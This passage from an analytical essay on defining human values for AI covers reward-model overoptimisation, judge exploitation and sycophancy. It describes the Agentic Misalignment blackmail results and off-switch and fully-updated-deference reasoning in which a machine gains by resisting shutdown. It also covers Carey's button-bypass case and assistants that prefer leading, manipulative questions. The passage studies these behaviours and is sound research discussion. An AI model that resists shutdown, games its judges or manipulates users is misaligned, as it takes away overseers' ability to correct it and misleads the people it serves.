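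Some psychologists doubt that Centaur explains even behaviour. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues (2025) tested its memory in *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory* and found that it could repeat far longer strings of digits than people, who manage about seven. A model can closely match human choices in the experiments it was trained on while producing them by a process very unlike a human one.

A model like Centaur could still help researchers build an account of values. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and a simple written theory of decision-making got wrong, then used them to improve the theory. Researchers who applied this method to Pete might find that the sight of the open box sways him, which the Boltzmann-rational learner missed, but the method would not show them that being swayed is a mistake.

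### What happens when a system optimises the judgement

Soares doubts that a language model's verdicts would make a safe target, even if they were as good as an ordinary person's. In his comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he distinguishes answering moral dilemmas from finding concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for". When Barnett asked whether ordinary people can do the second, Soares replied that they can't do it directly, or in a form that a superintelligent optimiser could use. Sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, he said, by pointing the system at something like their own considered wishes. He argued that pointing it at a language model's representation of those wishes would probably be worse, because small flaws in how the model represents people's reflection would grow into large differences in the wishes they reach.

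He also argued that good answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence. An AI might be unsure whether its goal is what people value or what they approve of, and it could find out by constructing something that looks good to people but isn't, and seeing whether they approve. The two goals lead to the same actions in familiar cases, but a powerful optimiser is likely to find the cases where they differ.

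Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured an effect of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. One large reward model played the part of the human, and they trained smaller ones to imitate its judgements. They then had a language model write n answers to each question and kept the one that the imitator scored highest. The true gain in quality, as judged by the large model, roughly followed the formula

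gain = d · (α − β · d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selection moves the answers away from what the language model would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the imitator. If α is 1 and β is 0.3 (invented values), the formula gives these results:

| Answers the imitator chooses from | True gain in quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 |
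| 180,000 | 0 |

The imitator's own score rises in every row of the table. At first, choosing from more answers finds better ones. Beyond about 43 answers, it increasingly selects ones that the imitator overrates, and by 180,000 the improvement has vanished. Larger imitators and more training data delayed the decline in the experiments. The large model provided the true value of any answer in the study, but nobody has such a reference for human values.

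The same problem appeared in a deployed product in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. Users' approval is a good sign of a helpful answer, but it becomes less reliable when a system is trained too heavily on it.

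In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to solve problems and used another to judge its answers. The first model stopped solving the problems and began replying with empty openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge often marked correct. Sometimes the judge even accepted a single colon. Training a new judge on examples of such replies largely fixed the fault, but the researchers could recognise the fault only because the problems had known answers. A similar fault would be much harder to detect in a model that judges moral questions.

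Barnett accepts part of this. He says in his replies that optimising a human-level specification of values to the extreme might produce "weird bugs", and that superintelligent systems will need further work on oversight. He hopes that large numbers of well-behaved systems at about human level will help with that work. He also thinks that judging a result is usually easier than producing it, so a judge can keep control of a somewhat more capable system. The two 2025 cases show that a judge does not automatically have this advantage, but they are not evidence that careful developers could never secure it.

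Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a superintelligence with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It could grant every wish without safeguards until someone wished for the end of humanity. It could hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. A language model today would reject all of these readings if asked, which is Barnett's point. But it would have to reject every bad reading that a far more capable system could invent, including ones no human writer has discussed.

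On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares narrow the disagreement by conceding that designers need not identify every human desire and give it a weight. In principle, they say, designers could build an AI that does what people mean, by pointing it at humanity and at what humans are trying to do. They consider this far beyond current techniques, and say it would require the right notion of "humanity" and of what its members are trying to do. So even this plan would need a definition of values, though a shorter one than a list of them. Somebody would still have to say, or train a system to recognise, whether Pete at the doughnut box is trying to enjoy himself or to stay healthy.

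### Whether systems act on what they can say

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, argues that chatbots do not use what they know as a basis for what they say, and that more data and training will not change this. However, a commenter on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* suggested that predicting and fulfilling a preference are basically the same in GPT-4, since it helps people by producing the text it predicts. Another commenter thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the open question was whether more powerful models would care robustly, meaning without competing goals, in new situations and under much stronger optimisation.

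Researchers can partly test that version of the question. Lynch and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's report *Agentic Misalignment*, gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Models from other companies did so too, and many wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before going ahead. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made it rarer but did not eliminate it.

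The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the percentages don't predict how often models blackmail people in practice. But the results show that a model can produce the right judgement and act against it within a few paragraphs. A better definition of values would not have helped, because these models already had the relevant one.

The central disagreement is about how much the good behaviour of today's AI systems should reassure anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is not therefore 95 per cent nice. Its motives may produce kind behaviour in training but different behaviour once it has many more options. Carlsmith agrees that strange motives are harder for people to predict. But he thinks that if current systems already behave well because of a mix of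 alien drives, their record of doing so in unfamiliar situations is some comfort about the future. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* also accepts the danger, but calls the core argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book much weaker than they claim.

Carlsmith's point seems right but limited. Good behavior in a new situation is some evidence that a system will behave well in others, and a failure like the blackmail is evidence against it. But neither kind of evidence comes from the situation that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares, in which an AI no longer depends on human approval.

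### Values written in prose

Developers already write down in ordinary language how they want their models to behave, and train the models on the text. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) introduced one method. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then uses the same principles to compare pairs of answers. The developers fit a reward function to those comparisons, much as in RLHF. The principles are therefore applied through a learned reward function, which has the same weaknesses as other learned reward functions.

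Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone make biological weapons, but relies mostly on explanation and judgement. The company writes that it uses words like "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever they ordinarily mean, and that Claude can try to be good without first settling what goodness is. This comes close to deliberately answering that no definition is needed. Remarks published in Daily Nous (2025) describe the character behind this approach as an "Aristotelian" notion of a good person, someone who is charitable and a good conversationalist, respects people's autonomy and knows when to be humorous.

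OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, puts more weight on whose instructions take priority. The company's rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build on its models, then those of users. The Model Spec also tells the model to consider what people intend as well as their literal words, and illustrates many of its rules with examples of good and bad answers.

Both documents leave a great deal to the model's interpretation. Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate values, such as a business's profits and fairness to its customers, and gave them to twelve models from four companies. The models' responses diverged sharply in more than 70,000 scenarios. When three language models judged whether responses complied with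 OpenAI's Model Spec, their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scenarios were deliberately hard, and experienced human judges also disagree about hard cases. But if three capable models can't agree on what a text requires, the text has not fixed the values of a system trained on it.

Prose can also have effects that nobody intended. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares write in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, another page accompanying their book, that this is bad whether or not the builders intended it, but for different reasons. If the builders were pushing Grok in some other direction, the result shows how little they could predict.

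Such a document only partly settles how a model should respond to Nadia's phone use. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing, and accepts a user's reliance on Claude if the user would endorse that reliance on reflection. This is a better instruction than "maximise engagement", and a model that followed it would probably help her to check her phone less. But "on reflection" raises all the difficulties in the previous section, including how long Nadia should reflect and what happens if her conclusion depends on which question she considers first. The model has to fill these gaps from what it has learned about how people use the phrase. It will usually do this sensibly, and if it hasn't been told that her father is in hospital, the sensible response would be to ask her.

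## Whether an assistant that asks and defers can do without a definition

Asking Nadia works because she knows something the assistant doesn't and can explain it in a few seconds. Some researchers want to build AI systems that rely on this kind of asking. They think an assistant that stays uncertain about what people want, asks when the answer matters, and accepts correction could be safe and useful long before anyone has a full account of human values.

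### A game in which only one player knows the goal

The formal version is the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others introduced in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it, a person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

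Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the assistant's actions, and θ is whatever determines the goal. The person knows θ. The assistant starts with only a probability for each possible θ and chooses actions that maximise the expected total reward given everything it has observed.

In RLHF, a system can earn reward by fooling its raters. An assistant in this game gains nothing that way, because its reward depends on θ, not on ratings. It also has a reason to learn more about θ.

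The person has a reason to help the assistant infer their goal. Suppose Nadia switches the kettle on. If she wants tea, that is the only sensible first step, but if any hot drink would do, she might equally have started the coffee machine. An observer who began with even odds on these two goals should now give tea a probability of 2/3. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this limit on what the observer can learn an "inference ceiling". It occurs when every action that is best for one goal is also among the best for another, so seeing one of them can't make the observer certain of the first goal. A person who knows that an assistant is trying to help can avoid this limit by doing something more informative, such as putting out the teapot or saying "tea".

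### When deferring pays

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used a small assistance game to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. Being switched off is worth 0.

Suppose Nadia's assistant is considering blocking her phone for the evening. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that the block would help her, which is worth 10, and a 20 per cent chance that she would miss urgent news from her sister, which is worth −20. Blocking the phone without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the assistant asks first and Nadia always decides correctly, she allows the block if it would help and stops it if it would not, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

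If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 only if e is below a third. The table shows the same calculation for more confident assistants.

| Assistant's probability that the block helps | Block without asking | Wait, if Nadia never errs | Wait, if she errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 33% |
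| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 4% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

If the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether its plan is good or bad. A machine that is certain of the person's preferences will wait only for someone who never errs. Sometimes we want a machine not to defer to someone who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

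They also derived a general formula for a machine whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² · S − |μ| · C

C is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. S measures how steeply the chance of permission rises as the plan gets better for the person. The machine defers because the person's decision gives it information about how good the plan is. If the off switch were triggered at random, S would be 0 and waiting could only lose value.

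Designers can't secure deference just by making a machine very uncertain. In the paper's simulations, a machine with more uncertainty than its evidence justified was more willing to wait but produced less value, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the person first sends the machine a signal about their preferences. It again finds that, with an imperfectly rational person, the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

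### When the machine has learned enough

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about the person only from whether they press the switch, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. If the assistant could discover Nadia's situation by reading her messages, it would do better to disable the switch, read them and act on them. Reading the messages and then deciding would be worth 8, while waiting for Nadia to decide would be worth 6.8 if she errs 10 per cent of the time.

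That might be tolerable if the assistant understood what was good for her. The page *updated deference*, which contains the 2017 passage Barnett quoted about a universe's true value, considers a machine whose way of learning values is faulty. The machine may defer while it is still learning, but once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer and will pursue whatever values it has learned. The page calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

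Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem with office supplies. Suppose a badly built learner has narrowed its account of human wishes to red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability, when its horrified programmers reach for the switch. Let a world full of the right item be worth 1 and a world full of the wrong one 0. Suppose also that what people would do if left to themselves is worth 0.6 by whichever standard is right. (The 0.6 is invented.)

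- Guessing, or making half of each, is worth 0.5.
- Accepting shutdown is worth 0.6.
- Resisting shutdown, finding out which item is right and then making it is worth 1.

Without the last option, the machine accepts shutdown. With a million candidates instead of two, a guess would be worth almost nothing, so the machine would accept shutdown even if human activity scored very low. Uncertainty therefore looks like a promising route to safety. But the last option is still worth 1, minus whatever value is lost by resisting, so a machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist from the start.

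One possible fix is to make the machine believe that it can't learn the right goal by observing people. But it accepts shutdown only because it expects people to pursue the right goal afterwards, and if their behaviour reflects that goal, the machine can learn from it. Another is to give the machine doubts that no evidence could resolve, but *updated deference* argues that the machine would then average over its remaining doubts and treat the average as a fixed goal.

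Russell answered the objection in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He argued that a rule for learning values is real progress over a list of values, just as an algorithm for square roots is over a guess at one root. He also maintained, for the reasons in the original paper, that the machine would let people switch it off. Yudkowsky accepted that a correct learning rule would almost certainly be much simpler than human values. But he replied that nobody would be able to switch the machine off if the rule were faulty, and that there would be no need to if the rule were perfect.

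Both points seem right. Uncertainty can keep a machine correctable while people are its best source of information. How long that lasts depends on the machine's abilities, and what happens afterward depends on its learning rule. If that rule treats doughnuts as Pete's deepest wish, the assistant will eventually become confident enough to ignore his complaints.

### When the reward model is wrong

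Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that deference can fail before a system has learned anything. In his game, the system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action therefore either gains 2 or loses 50. A person who knows θ recommends an action.

In one case out of ten, a programmer gets a sign wrong, and the system calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. This gives either 2 or 54, both more than the safe action offers, so the system takes the risk whatever the person recommends. In 5 per cent of games, this happens when θ is 1, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the game has a negative expected value however well the person plays.

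Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty system compares the 0 it would get by shutting down with the 2 or 54 it expects from continuing. The person's advice can teach it the true value of θ, but it will still draw the wrong conclusion. If the designers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can recommend the safe action and shut down any system that ignores that advice. The expected value of the game is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But a faulty system that can bypass the button will do so.

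Carey tries rewarding the system for shutting down, but then working systems shut themselves down too. If the reward exactly equals what the system would have gained by continuing from the point where the button works, the system is indifferent at that point between shutting down and continuing. Even then, it will avoid the button if doing so brings a slight gain, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

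Carey chose payoffs that let one fault outweigh everything else, so his numbers don't show how likely such a failure is. They do show that the off-switch theorem depends on the machine having correct probabilities and the correct form of the reward function. A machine could in principle be uncertain about those too, but Carey argues that it would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and that reasoning over all those possibilities is intractable. He would rather rely on one small, verified component that obeys shutdown commands. Errors in the machine's model of the human cause trouble in the same way, and can badly distort the rewards it infers.

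### What happens when people build these assistants

For years, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person sees a translucent blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to help build the house without seeing the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

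A standard reinforcement learning method barely helped. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero, the new method, trains a network to predict the house and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to plan ahead. With a simulated person, it built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3 per cent and saved the person about four actions.

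Sixteen volunteers then each built a house under four conditions. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. The AssistanceZero assistant also significantly reduced their work. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest of them.

The result depended on the human model. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight models, and the two that treated people as rational or Boltzmann-rational produced the worst assistants. Those two models finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of five real players, recorded over 18 sessions.

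This is good evidence that uncertain assistants can work, but weaker evidence about values, because the experimenters gave each volunteer a single, fixed and fully drawn goal. Nobody had to decide whether a volunteer who put a window in the wrong place had made a mistake or changed their mind.

Assistants based on language models face vaguer requests. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that these models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when answering it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found that models asked fewer questions when given more time to reason. They propose a method called REVOIR, which uses a language model to list what the user might mean, simulates the user's answer to a possible question, and asks the question only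 if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of answering.

If answering a question is a loss of 1 for Nadia, asking about the phone is worth 8 − 1 = 7 and acting at once is worth 4, so REVOIR would ask. If she could easily lift the block herself, a mistake might be a loss of only 2. Acting at once would then be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, so the assistant should act and let her correct any mistake.

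In simulated cooking tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of those preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions. When users could correct REVOIR afterwards, it asked less and needed fewer clarifications overall. The users were simulated, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call tests with real people an important next step. The method also uses a language model to score how well each plan fits each possible intention, so it depends heavily on that model's judgement of what a good result is.

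### Learning less, and staying correctable

All these assistants learn only what a task requires, such as the shape of a house or the milk for an omelette. Christiano calls this narrow value learning, in contrast to ambitious value learning, which aims at what a person ultimately wants. A narrow learner can use a crude model of humans. But a narrow goal is safest when the assistant's powers are narrow too. The Minecraft assistant could only move around and place or break blocks, whereas a very capable system with the narrow goal of curing cancer could do almost anything the goal left unspecified.

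A related proposal is to build *corrigible* systems, which follow instructions and accept correction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Soares and others, who define such a system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". It should shut down when told to, without trying to prevent the order or bring it about, and any systems it creates should obey too. The attraction is that designers could get human values wrong at first and still repair the system.

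Burns and colleagues (2023) apply similar reasoning to an AI research assistant. They argue that researchers could align one without solving human values, then use it to help align more capable systems. This seems plausible for much of the work, since checking a proof or running an experiment doesn't require a view on what is good for a particular person. But the assistant would still have to report failures honestly and recognise when an experiment was too dangerous to run.

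Smart and colleagues complain that alignment researchers often adopt ready-made values such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness without checking whether their systems act on them. Their complaint is about the field in general, but it applies to any plan that postpones defining human values, because training an assistant to be "harmless" already relies on somebody's account of harm. Such a plan also leaves the hardest part for later, when people would have to judge the assistant's proposals for a more powerful system's goals.

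### Why manipulation brings the question back

Charlie Steiner argues in *New year, new research agenda post* that attempts to avoid modelling human values tend to fail where their simplifying assumptions matter. His example is a system that assumes people can't be manipulated. If it maximises what people appear to want, it will become extremely manipulative, because it will take their high ratings as evidence that they love being deceived.

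Asking questions doesn't remove the danger, because the assistant chooses how to ask. Suppose Nadia answers a neutral question about the phone correctly 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that she says yes to a leading question, such as "Shall I help you have a peaceful evening?", 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the block would help her.

| How the assistant asks | Chance that she says yes | Actual expected benefit to her |
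|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 74% | 6.8 |
| Leading question | 90% | 3.6 |

An assistant that counts every yes from Nadia as a sign of what she wants will prefer leading questions. An assistance game avoids this if its model of the human includes the effect of a question's wording, because the assistant then learns nothing from a yes that Nadia would have given whatever she wanted. But somebody has to put that effect into the model or choose the data from which the assistant learns it.

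Steiner thinks it is tricky to avoid manipulation without sophisticated value learning, because calling something manipulation means disregarding some of the preferences a person reveals. Someone has to decide, for example, that one person's new taste for conspiracy theories doesn't count and that another's relief after therapy does. Similarly, he argues that assistance games can handle irrational people only if the designers specify how those people err and which events count as their actions. Otherwise the system infers the values of whatever fits the role its model assigns to the person.

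He says training language models on human preferences could work, and that there are probably ways to avoid such failures with less theory. His own plan is to solve value learning first, and he lists many "miracles" it would need. In his sketch, the system would learn how people want to be modelled. For example, a smoker might want it to treat his smoking as an addiction, even though a model in which he simply wants cigarettes predicts his behaviour well.

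Designers could also limit manipulation with cruder rules, such as requiring fixed wording for important questions or preventing the system from planning how a user's opinions will change. These rules would help and require much less than a theory of values. But designers would still have to decide which wording is neutral, and the gamblers in Las Vegas ranked the same bets in opposite orders depending on which of two reasonable questions researchers asked.

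### How much each scheme still has to define

| Scheme | What somebody still has to specify |
|---|---|
| Assistance with one task | The possible goals, and how people behave when they pursue them |
| REVOIR | What counts as a good result for each possible meaning of a request, and what a question costs the user |
| A research assistant | Honest and competent research, and the risks it may not take |
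| A correctable system | Who may give orders, what counts as a correction, and what counts as interfering with one |
| An assistance game covering a person's whole life | How the person errs, how others influence them, and which of their changing judgements should count |

The cases in the first two rows need only a local definition, which engineers can test by checking whether users get what they asked for. The case in the last row needs nearly everything Sotala required of a definition of values, plus the normative assumptions his definition left open.

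The correctable system falls in between. Suppose Pete tells it at nine o'clock to keep him away from the doughnuts, and at eleven tells it to bring him one. The second order could be a correction or the lapse he wanted help avoiding. Designers can have the system always follow the latest order, in which case it will bring him the doughnut. This rule needs no theory of Pete's values and leaves him in control. If they want the system to refuse, they have to specify when an earlier order overrides a later one, and how Pete can still overrule the system if he has really changed his mind.
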